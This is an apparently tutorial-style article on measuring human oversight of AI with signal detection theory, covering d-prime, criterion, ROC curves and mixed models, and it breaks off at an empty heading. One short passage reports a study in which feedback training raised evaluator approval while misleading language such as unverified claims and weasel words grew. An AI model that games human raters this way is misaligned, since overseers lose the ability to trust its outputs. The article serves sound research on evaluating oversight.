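# Discernment versus blanket skepticism: testing whether an intervention helps human overseers of AI

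## Two ways an overseer can catch more errors

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. In the simplest case, one person, the overseer, looks at one output at a time, such as an answer, a diagnosis or a piece of code, and accepts or rejects it. Overseers miss errors, and researchers and companies have tried many interventions to help them, such as training courses, warnings about the system's mistakes, debates between AI advisers and critiques from a second model. The natural way to judge an intervention is to count the errors that overseers catch before and after it. That count rises if overseers get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, which is discernment, but it also rises if they reject more of everything, which is blanket skepticism.

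Suppose a reviewer checks an AI system's answers to tax questions. Her employer tests her on a batch of 100 answers, 50 wrong and 50 right. She rejects 30 of the wrong ones. The employer then shows her a warning that the system often confidently states falsehoods, and gives her a new batch with the same mix and difficulty. This time she rejects 40 of the wrong ones.

The 40 alone don't show whether she has improved. The warning may have led her to look up each figure in the tax code, so that she noticed errors she would have missed before. Or she may read exactly as she did before and now send back anything she doubts even slightly. To tell which, we need to see what she did with the right answers, which make up the other half of the batch.

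| | Before the warning | After, if she tells right from wrong better | After, if she is only more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she rejects (hits) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (misses) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers she rejects (false alarms) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers she accepts (correct acceptances) | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

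These four outcomes cover every accept-or-reject decision for which someone knows the right answer. Two independent rates are enough to describe an overseer's record. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that she rejects, and the remaining bad outputs are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that she rejects, and the remaining good outputs are correct acceptances. A test that measures only the hit rate therefore leaves out half the information.

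In *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), the psychologist John Wixted illustrates this with a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, later sees the same 25 again, and says "yes" each time when asked whether the face is familiar. This perfect score could come from someone with an excellent memory or from someone with complete amnesia who says yes to everything. Telling the two apart requires mixing in new faces, and Wixted calls leaving them out a surprisingly common mistake in published research. The equivalent mistake in oversight is to test overseers only on flawed outputs, since an overseer who rejects everything would then get a perfect score.

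The pattern in the table's suspicious column has also appeared in a real experiment, with AI models as the overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. They varied how detailed an account of the assistant's own checking came with each recommendation. Across the five models, the hit rate rose only from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would not have noticed that this model was rejecting nearly all the correct recommendations.

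### Two curves and a cut-off

An example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains why hits and false alarms tend to rise together. Someone on a street on a foggy night hears a sound like footsteps. The listener combines the faint cues (a sound, an outline, a trace of perfume) into a single impression of how strong the evidence is that somebody is there. That strength varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same, because the fog and the listener's nervous system vary too.

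The tax reviewer is in the same position. Each answer gives her some amount of evidence that it contains a fault, such as a rate that looks too high, a rule she does not recognize, or a step that does not follow. Wrong answers give more evidence on average, but some read smoothly and give almost none, and some right answers look odd. A plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs among the right answers forms a hump. The wrong answers form another hump, further towards the strong end, and the two overlap. In the standard version of the theory, both are bell curves of equal width.

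To make a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer has to draw a line on the scale and reject every answer beyond it. In the wrong-answer hump, the answers beyond the line are hits and the rest are misses. In the right-answer hump, the answers beyond the line are false alarms and the rest are correct acceptances.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two humps relative to their width. It measures how well the overseer separates bad outputs from good ones, regardless of how ready she is to reject outputs in general. The criterion is the position of the line, which represents how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects an output. When she lowers the criterion, more of both humps falls above the line, so hits and false alarms rise together. In the last column of the table, the reviewer has her original ability but a lower criterion, which produces 40 hits and 20 false alarms. In the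 middle column, she gets 40 hits while her false alarms stay at 10, which is possible only if the humps have moved apart. A real intervention may change both sensitivity and criterion, and then an analyst needs the formulas that turn the two rates into separate measures of each.

The criterion is also much easier to move than sensitivity. Wixted observes that no rule fixes where it belongs, and that instructions, incentives and pressure for speed all affect it. Landy attributes shifts to how common the observer believes signals are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A warning that an AI system often makes mistakes affects both, since it raises the reviewer's estimate of how many answers are wrong and reminds her that it is bad to let one through. It gives her no information about what a wrong answer looks like. Under this theory, a warning alone should lower the criterion and leave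 sensitivity roughly unchanged, unless it also makes her read more carefully. Experiments are needed to test whether it lowers the criterion or makes her more careful.

A shift of this kind can occur without changing overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant spotting a theme that was present, so the criterion measured how readily people declared a theme present, not how readily they rejected the AI's output. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Knowledge of the task was associated with better sensitivity but had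 no effect on the criterion, which is evidence against the idea that expert overseers would be immune to the shift.

### Radar operators and psychophysics

These ideas are known as signal detection theory. Their earliest source is psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860 on the insight that a perception is a noisy measurement. Fechner measured sensitivity by hits, and he and his successors corrected for false alarms only approximately. Acoustics Today (2021) recounts that in the 1950s Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the mathematics of an ideal signal detector, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets developed the approach further and set it out in a 1966 textbook that is still the classic reference.

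Accounts differ on how much signal detection theory owes to radar. The Association for Psychological Science, in *John Swets*, credits Swets with borrowing the idea from radar experts of the Second World War. Acoustics Today treats radar as a later application of a theory developed mainly for laboratory experiments. Either way, the radar operator's task illustrates the problem. A blip on a noisy screen may be a plane or nothing, so an operator who reports every blip will never miss a plane but will raise false alarms. Researchers have since applied the same analysis to baggage screeners and to radiologists who read mammograms.

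### What depends on human approval

Human judgments affect AI systems before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, people assess a model's responses. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual forms of assessment: a yes or no, a ranking of several responses, or a free-text comment. Developers then train a second model to generalize from these assessments and tune the first model to score well on it. Annotators therefore reward the model for an error when they miss it, and penalize the model for good work when they raise a false alarm.

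High approval after such training is weak evidence of quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after this kind of training. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, including unverified claims and weasel words, also became more frequent. These were satisfaction ratings, not accept-or-reject decisions, so the results are only indirect evidence about overseers.

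Approval also determines which outputs get used. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it enters the patient's file is the last check on that report, and reviewing the AI's average performance later won't undo a mistake she lets through.

The law increasingly relies on the same check. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what those people must be able to do, including disregard, override or reverse an output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties are not yet in force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as those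 in education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

There is no settled way for an authority to establish that oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. An authority that chose to test would still have to decide what to count. If it counted only errors caught, an organization could pass by telling its staff to reject more of the AI's outputs.

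### Overseeing AI as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating the detection of AI errors as a signal detection problem. They argue that oversight can be effective only if people detect errors reliably. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either one. The proposal is a research framework and does not show that any intervention works.

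Its most original part concerns unfairness, which Langer and his co-authors count as an error alongside inaccuracy. Anyone who measures sensitivity to unfairness must choose a standard of fairness before testing overseers, because the standard determines which of the four outcomes each decision falls under. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, reuse their example of an AI system that selects job applicants for interview. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider has set 80% as the minimum, the selection is unfair and an overseer who rejects it scores a hit. An overseer who finds the process fair on other grounds would call the same rejection a false alarm.

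The theory assumes that evidence reaches the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens, as part of a general framework for human oversight. It also treats monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. The cues must first be available, which they are not if the system hides them, delays them or scatters them over several screens. The overseer must then notice them, which a poor interface, fatigue or lack of training can prevent. Finally, she must interpret them correctly, giving each its proper weight.

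A cue that never reaches the overseer, or that she never notices, cannot help separate the two curves, so failures of availability and detection limit sensitivity. Interpretation can affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A reviewer who learns that a missing citation is a better sign of error than a clumsy sentence gains sensitivity. But Gaube and colleagues also list the perceived costs of errors and of interventions among the influences on interpretation, and those act on the criterion. They add that an overseer needs the authority and willingness to intervene, and that productivity targets may reward quick acceptance. A low rejection rate at work can therefore come from people who noticed errors but accepted the output anyway.

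### What each kind of mistake costs

The harm a miss does depends on what the output is for. Landy's examples are a screener who lets a weapon onto a plane and a doctor who sends a sick patient home. A needless bag search does little harm by comparison. When misses are that harmful, an overseer may be right to reject readily, even with no gain in sensitivity. But the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that a person who is less accurate than the AI system they are checking does better by leaning towards acceptance.

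One false alarm does little harm, but false alarms add up when most outputs are good. Suppose 5% of the tax system's answers are wrong in daily use, and the reviewer checks 1,000 answers with the same catch and false alarm rates as in the table. Before the warning, she catches 30 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects 190 of the 950 right ones. If the warning has only made her more suspicious, she catches 40 and rejects 380. She has caught ten more errors but rejected 190 more good answers, which somebody must now redo or do without. More than nine in ten of her rejections are mistaken. Colleagues who discover this have reason to stop listening to her, and if they do, they will ignore her correct objections too.

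Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. They warn that measures against it may lead people to discount AI outputs too heavily, and that providers have an incentive to encourage this in order to comply, for instance by telling overseers to doubt the system. The resulting harm would fall on the organization that uses the system and the people it makes decisions about, such as an applicant whose correct assessment an overseer has rejected, rather than on the provider.

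## Computing sensitivity and criterion from accept and reject decisions

If an analyst knows which test outputs were good and which were bad, they can compute an overseer's sensitivity and criterion in a spreadsheet in four steps.

1. Sort the overseer's decisions by the true quality of the output, with decisions on bad outputs in one group and decisions on good outputs in the other.
2. Calculate the hit rate, H (the share of bad outputs she rejected), and the false-alarm rate, F (the share of good ones).
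3. Convert both rates to z-scores, z(H) and z(F).
4. Calculate sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion as c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. The symbol d′ reads "d prime".

### What a z-score measures

A z-score gives a position on a bell curve as the number of standard deviations, the usual measure of the curve's width, above or below the centre. About 68% of any bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre, and about 95% within two. The proportion of the curve below a given z-score is the same for every bell curve, so a proportion p can be converted to a z-score, written z(p). Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Wixted lists NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R and norminv in MATLAB as functions that do this conversion.

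Suppose an overseer judges 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones, and rejects 60 of the bad and 20 of the good. In the picture of two humps and a line, 20% of the good outputs lie beyond her line, so the line is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the good hump. Since 60% of the bad outputs lie beyond it, the line is 0.25 standard deviations below the centre of the bad hump. The distance between the two centres, d′, is therefore 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 standard deviations. The formula gives the same result, since z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09.

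The criterion c is how far her line is above the midpoint between the two centres. Here the midpoint is 0.55 above the centre of the good hump and her line is at 0.84, so c is 0.29. She leans towards accepting if c is positive and towards rejecting if it is negative. If c is zero, she accepts bad outputs at the same rate as she rejects good ones.

A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell bad outputs from good. If her criterion is zero, she judges about 69% of each kind correctly at a d′ of 1, about 84% at a d′ of 2, and about 93% at a d′ of 3.

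d′ can be negative, and a large negative value needs an explanation. In an exercise from WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, a construction worker says that noise at work has made him totally deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a sound on 10% of the trials that contain one and on 50% of the trials that do not, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would report sounds equally often on both kinds of trial, so this man probably heard some of them and denied it. In a trial of overseers, a clearly negative d′ more often means that someone confused the two buttons or that the analyst reversed the coding of the answers. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, add that people may have noticed a real cue but interpreted it backwards.

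### A warning and a training course compared

An overseer who starts from the baseline above could receive one of two interventions, a warning that the AI system often makes mistakes or a training course on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

| | Baseline | After the warning | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected, out of 100 | 60 | 76 | 68 |
| Good outputs rejected, out of 100 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
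| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.31 |

(The values of d′ and c, and the changes in them given below, come from unrounded z-scores.)

Only the training improved discernment. It raised d′ by 0.45 and hardly changed the criterion, while the warning lowered the criterion by 0.45 and left d′ unchanged. An evaluator who counted only caught errors would choose the warning, because overseers caught 76 errors with it and 68 with the training.

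The trained overseer could also catch as many bad outputs as the warned one if her employer wanted more rejections. With a d′ of 1.55, she could lower her criterion until she rejected 35 good outputs, as the warned overseer does, and she would then catch about 88 bad ones. The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on the base rate.

Confusing sensitivity with criterion can lead an organization to choose the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to report a fault. Remedies for that problem would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

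### Reading figures from other studies

Researchers define these quantities differently, so anyone comparing published values has to check the definitions first. *Beyond AI advice*, for instance, defines a hit as accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Both rates cover only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Under that definition of a hit, the baseline overseer above has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Her d′ is still 1.09, but her c becomes −0.29, because a negative value now means she leans towards accepting. Zloteanu and Vuorre note that the choice of which class to treat as the signal affects the signs of the estimates but not their size.

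Reports may also measure the criterion from different points. WISE compares two people with hit rates of 82% and false-alarm rates of 24% and 40%. Their d′ values are 1.62 and 1.17. The tutorial gives their criteria as 0.71 and 0.25, measured from the centre of the noise distribution (the good outputs, in oversight). The statistic c is measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal distributions, which gives −0.10 and −0.33. A positive criterion in one report and a negative one in another may therefore describe the same behaviour. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c.

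Older studies often report β instead of c, where β is the height of the signal distribution at the overseer's cutoff divided by the height of the noise distribution there. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that β, unlike c, varies with d′. In the running example, training raises c only from 0.29 to 0.31 but raises β from 1.38 to 1.61, which a reader could mistake for a substantial change in readiness to reject.

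### Perfect scores

The formulas give no finite values when an overseer rejects every bad output or accepts every good one. A bell curve extends forever in both directions, so z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. Wixted expects anyone who runs a yes-or-no test to meet this problem. If it affects many participants, he attributes it to the test. The items may be too easy or too few, or something in the procedure may push people to an extreme criterion. He recommends fixing the procedure first and correcting only the few extreme rates that remain.

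Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the two usual corrections. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs used to calculate the rate. An overseer who rejects 25 bad outputs out of 25 therefore gets a hit rate of 0.98. The log-linear rule adjusts every overseer's rates, extreme or not, by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of bad outputs and to the number of good ones. With 100 outputs of each kind, this adjustment makes little difference unless the rates are extreme. The baseline d′ in the running example would fall from 1.09 to 1.08.

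Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of true sensitivity, criterion and number of trials, and compared the average estimate with the truth. The log-linear rule was usually closer, and its errors were always underestimates. The 1/(2N) rule could be too high or too low, which makes its errors harder to allow for.

Neither rule worked well for observers with an extreme criterion. When the true d′ was 1 and the simulated observer raised false alarms 95% of the time, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 with 100 trials. So if a warning drives overseers to reject nearly everything, their estimated d′ may drop even though they discriminate as well as before, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the warning harmed their discernment.

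When an overseer rejects nearly all bad outputs, even a corrected d′ depends heavily on the number of outputs tested. Suppose she rejects all of 10 bad outputs and 3 of 10 good ones. With the log-linear correction, her d′ is 2.16. With the same percentages on 100 outputs of each kind, it would be 3.10. If she had missed one of the 10 bad outputs, it would be 1.57. These differences are large because z-scores change slowly near 50% and quickly near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.03 to a z-score, whereas going from 98% to 99% adds 0.27.

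*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) illustrates this problem. A hit meant labelling an AI-generated portrait as AI. Claude Fable 5 had a perfect hit rate, which gave it a d′ of 5.50 before correction and 3.41 after. GPT-5.5 was not at the ceiling, and the correction only lowered its d′ from 2.49 to 2.42. Each human participant judged 10 real and 10 AI portraits, so under the log-linear rule even a flawless participant could score no higher than 3.38. A model that judged 66 real and 132 AI portraits could reach about 5.1. Near the ceiling, part of any gap between people and models therefore reflects how many portraits each judged.

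### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A set of accept-or-reject decisions gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, so it describes the overseer at a single criterion. An analyst can learn more by asking the overseer how sure she is. Suppose the baseline overseer rates every output on a four-point scale and rejects those she rates 3 or 4.

| Rating | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
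| 4, surely faulty | 29 | 5 |
| 3, probably faulty | 31 | 15 |
| 2, probably fine | 26 | 30 |
| 1, surely fine | 14 | 50 |

Stanislaw and Todorov treat each boundary between ratings as a criterion. If only a rating of 4 counts as a rejection, the hit rate is 29% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If 3 and 4 both count, the rates are 60% and 20%, as before. If 2, 3 and 4 all count, they are 86% and 50%. A four-point scale therefore yields three pairs of rates, and a six-point scale would yield five.

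Each of these pairs is a point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots hits on the vertical axis against false alarms on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the overseer rejects nothing, to the top right, where she rejects everything. It is a straight diagonal for an overseer who cannot tell good from bad, and it bows further towards the top left as sensitivity increases. A change of criterion moves an overseer along her curve, while a change of sensitivity moves her to a different one. In the running example, the warned overseer is on almost exactly the same curve as at baseline, but further up it, and the trained overseer is on a higher curve.

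The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes sensitivity across all criteria. It equals the proportion of times the overseer would pick out the bad output if she saw it alongside a good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When the two humps are bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a z-score back into a proportion (pnorm in R). This gives 0.78 for the baseline, 0.78 after the warning and 0.86 after the training.

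Joining the plotted points with straight lines gives a slightly smaller area, 0.76 for the ratings above, because the lines run below the curve between points. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore prefer to fit a smooth curve.

The conversion also works in reverse, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) calculated d′ from AUC for language models that judged whether texts came from AI or from people, so that the result would not depend on each model's threshold. The study also tested whether signal detection theory suited these judgments. It changed the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts, both of which should alter response bias but not sensitivity.

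Ratings also help with perfect scores. Hautus notes that an overseer who uses the whole scale will rarely have a rate of 0 or 1 at every boundary, and an analyst can merge neighbouring ratings where such a rate occurs. The analyst can then estimate d′ from the rates the overseer actually produced.

### When the two humps differ in width

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies as much among bad outputs as among good ones. However, Vuorre's tutorial, *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017), reports that experiments in many fields have found more variation among signals than among noise. The evidence plausibly varies more among bad AI outputs too, since some errors are obvious and others are very hard to notice.

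If the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion even though the humps don't move. Suppose the bad hump is one and a half times as wide as the good one, and the overseer again starts by rejecting 60 bad outputs and 20 good ones. The table shows what happens if she changes only her criterion.

| Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs rejected | d′ by the usual formula | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 1.36 | 0.75 |
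| 20% | 60% | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 35% | 71% | 0.94 | 0.75 |

An intervention would seem to improve her discernment if it only made her more lenient, and to harm it if it only made her stricter. The conclusion about the warning in the running example also depends on the assumption that the humps are equally wide. With humps this unequal, changing only her criterion would have produced 71 catches at 35 false alarms. The warned overseer made 76 catches, so the warning would have improved her discernment a little after all.

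The conclusion that training improved sensitivity is more secure. The trained overseer catches more bad outputs and rejects fewer good ones, and a shift in criterion alone cannot do both, however wide the two distributions are. When an intervention raises both hits and false alarms, the analyst needs to know the shape of the ROC curve to tell whether sensitivity changed.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the assumption can be tested with ratings, but not with a single pair of rates per person. The analyst converts each pair of rates from the ratings to z-scores, plots z(H) against z(F) and fits a straight line. The slope is the width of the good hump divided by the width of the bad one. A slope of 1 means the widths are equal. In the example above, the slope would be 0.67.

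If the slope clearly differs from 1, the analyst should not report d′ alone. Wixted recommends either AUC, which needs no assumption about the shape of the humps, or dₐ, which allows for different widths. The dₐ measure divides the distance between the centres by an average of the two widths (the square root of the mean of their squares), and equals 0.96 at every criterion in the table. For trials that recorded only accept-or-reject decisions, *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* describes a model that also estimates the width of the signal hump.

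### Why pooling distorts sensitivity

Trials involve many overseers, and calculating a single d′ from all their decisions combined usually gives too low a figure. Suppose two overseers are equally good at telling bad outputs from good but differ in caution. One rejects 29% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, while the other rejects 86% and 50%. These are two of the points from the ratings table, and each gives a d′ of about 1.09. If both overseers judge the same number of outputs, their pooled rates are 57.5% and 27.5%, which give a d′ of 0.79. This happens because the ROC curve bows upwards, so the average of two points on it falls below it.

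Pooling decisions across overseers can create a false effect in a trial. Suppose half the overseers heed a warning and the other half ignore it. Their criteria move further apart, so the pooled d′ falls even if no individual has become worse at spotting errors.

Calculating d′ for each person and averaging the results removes this distortion but leaves another, because each person's rates still pool different outputs. Some outputs draw more rejections than others of the same quality. Zloteanu and Vuorre describe the same problem in lie detection, where some speakers strike most people as dishonest whether or not they are lying. They warn that ignoring such differences can make sensitivity estimates too low. It also makes results look more certain than they are, because the analysis treats the speakers in the experiment as if they were the only ones of interest.

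### Estimating both quantities with a mixed model

The remedy is a regression that predicts each single decision and lets both people and outputs vary. Statisticians call it a probit mixed model. "Probit" refers to the z-score conversion, and "mixed" to the combination of effects that all overseers share with deviations particular to one person or one output. In its basic form it reads:

z(probability of rejection) = b₀ + b₁ × quality + b₂ × intervention + b₃ × quality × intervention + person + output

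Quality is +0.5 for a bad output and −0.5 for a good one. Intervention is 1 for decisions made with the intervention and 0 for those made without it. The person term accounts for how far an overseer's criterion and sensitivity differ from the average. The output term accounts for how much more or less often overseers reject a given output than others of the same quality.

With this coding, the numbers that the model estimates are the quantities from the start of the section. Setting the person and output terms aside, the running example gives these values:

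| | Meaning | Warning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | baseline criterion with its sign reversed (−c) | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| b₁ | baseline d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| b₂ | how far the intervention lowers c | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| b₃ | how far the intervention raises d′ | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The interaction, b₃, estimates the improvement in discernment. A large b₁ shows only that overseers could already tell good from bad, and a large b₂ shows that they now reject more of everything. *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory*, a study of how well people remember political advertisements, interprets its results the same way, with effects on bias appearing as changes to the intercept and effects on sensitivity as interactions with the item's true status.

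In the R package brms, which Zloteanu and Vuorre use, the formula is `reject ~ quality * intervention + (quality | person) + (1 | output)`. The analyst must specify the probit link, because many programs default to a logistic link, which gives coefficients that are not in units of d′. If every overseer works both with and without the intervention, the model should also let the intervention's effects vary from person to person.

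The model needs no correction for perfect scores because it estimates everyone's sensitivity and criterion together and pulls extreme individual estimates towards the group average, most strongly for people who made few decisions. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes this approach as a compromise between treating all participants as identical and analysing each one separately.

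The model also gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate, unlike the hand calculation. Vuorre's tutorial fits a simpler version to one person's 300 answers in a memory test. That person's d′ is 1.37 when calculated by hand and 1.38 in the model, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.68. If 300 decisions leave that much uncertainty, a few dozen from one overseer provide little evidence about whether her discernment has changed.

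Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, ran both methods on a synthetic copy of the data from an experiment in which 106 people each judged 40 videos as lies or truths. Both put the average d′ at almost exactly zero. But averaging hand-calculated values gave a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10, while the mixed model gave one from −0.37 to 0.36, about four times as wide. Most of the difference comes from the videos, which varied far more in how readily people called them lies than the people varied in their overall tendency to answer "lie". With only 40 videos, an analyst cannot be sure how people would do on others, and the narrower interval does not account for that uncertainty.

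The participants had received one of two kinds of training or none, so Zloteanu and Vuorre could also estimate the interaction. Under their model, the probability that training had raised d′ was about 99% for each kind. One kind was bogus, so a positive interaction alone does not show that a course's content was responsible. They also asked whether the gain was large enough to matter, counting any change in d′ smaller than 0.1 as negligible. For the bogus training, the probability of a negligible effect was about 6%. They chose the 0.1 limit arbitrarily for the demonstration and advise researchers to base theirs on theory or practical need.

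When overseers give confidence ratings, a cumulative probit model replaces the yes-or-no model. It estimates d′ and one criterion for each boundary between adjacent ratings. Vuorre's tutorial shows how to extend it to bell curves of unequal width.

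## Common measures that mistake one for the other

Many trials report simpler measures than d′ and c, such as the share of errors caught or the percentage of correct decisions. These can change when overseers merely become more willing to reject. We can test each measure on the running example. The warning moved the criterion and left d′ at 1.09, while the training raised d′ to 1.55 and hardly moved the criterion, so a good measure of discernment should stay the same after the warning and rise after the training.

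### Errors caught

The share of errors caught is the hit rate, H. It doesn't count false alarms, which is why the warning scored higher than the training in the running example.

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) describes a misinformation study that tested people only on manipulative statements. Some participants first watched a short video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy. All participants then read a statement that used the technique and tried to pick the technique from a list. Those who had watched the video did better, but the result doesn't show whether they would also have found manipulation in statements that had none.

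The hit rate can favour the wrong intervention, as a recent experiment with AI shows. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place, then accept the system's move or object to it. One group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely. Another saw the same descriptions, with an expression of doubt added whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. The second group objected to more of the wrong moves (50% against 43%), but also to more of the correct ones (40% against 21%). Calculated from these group averages, d′ was 0.61 for the descriptions alone and 0.25 with the added doubts. The difference in discrimination was not statistically significant, so the doubts may not have made discrimination worse, but an evaluator who counted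 only the errors caught would have preferred the messages with doubts.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that true news is far more common than false news, so an intervention that makes people doubt everything mostly makes them doubt true content. Similarly, if an AI system's outputs are mostly good, an intervention that makes overseers doubt everything mostly makes them doubt good outputs.

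The number of errors caught is a safe measure if the false-alarm rate appears beside it and has not risen. It can also be a reasonable first outcome to measure when overseers accept AI output too readily. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people may believe falsehoods because they demand too little evidence, even if they can tell true from false quite well. An intervention could then succeed without raising d′. They still want researchers to measure d′, because no intervention should lower it.

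### Accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, takes false alarms into account. It equals p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F), where p is the base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. An overseer who behaves the same way can therefore get a different score when the base rate changes.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Baseline | After the warning | After the training |
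|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 66% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 70.5% | 77% |
| 80% | 64% | 74% | 72% |

The warning raises accuracy when more than about 48% of outputs are bad and lowers it when fewer are. With enough bad outputs, it looks better than the training. Researchers who fill a test set with errors so that they have enough to study may therefore recommend a warning that would lower accuracy in daily use. If 5% of outputs were bad, an overseer who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time, which is higher than all three scores in the first row.

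Testing people on equal numbers of good and bad items removes the effect of the base rate but not that of the criterion. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes everything and someone who disbelieves everything can get the same number of answers right. Between those extremes, moving c from 1 to 0 raises the accuracy of an overseer with a d′ of 1.10 from 63% to 71% on a balanced test. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, depends on the criterion in the same way, whatever the mix of outputs.

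Accuracy is a valid measure of how many decisions will be right at a stated base rate, but not of discernment. It is enough for choosing between interventions if that base rate matches the one in actual use and wrongly accepting an output does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

### Differences between rates

Another common score subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. It works well in the running example, where it is 0.40 at baseline, 0.41 after the warning and 0.54 after the training. But the warning happened to move c across zero, from 0.29 to −0.16, and the score changes little over that range.

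Overseers might instead start out very lenient, with a d′ of 1.10 and a c of 1. They reject 33% of bad outputs and 6% of good ones, so H − F is 0.27. If a warning moves c to 0, they reject 71% of bad outputs and 29% of good ones, and H − F rises to 0.42. That gain is slightly larger than the one the training produced, but these overseers are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. A further warning that moved c to −1 would lower H − F to 0.27 again. For any given d′, H − F is highest when c is zero. It would be independent of the criterion only if the ROC curve were a straight line parallel to the diagonal.

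Poelitz and colleagues call this difference "action discrimination", and in their data it agrees with d′. People who saw only the AI system's ordinary messages scored 0.7 percentage points, and precise descriptions raised this to 21.5. The score reached 37.3 when the researchers also added expressions of doubt to about half of the moves they knew to be wrong. The corresponding values of d′, calculated from the group averages, are 0.02, 0.61 and 0.98. Readers can check this agreement only because Poelitz and colleagues also report separately how often people accepted correct moves and wrong moves.

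### Differences between average ratings

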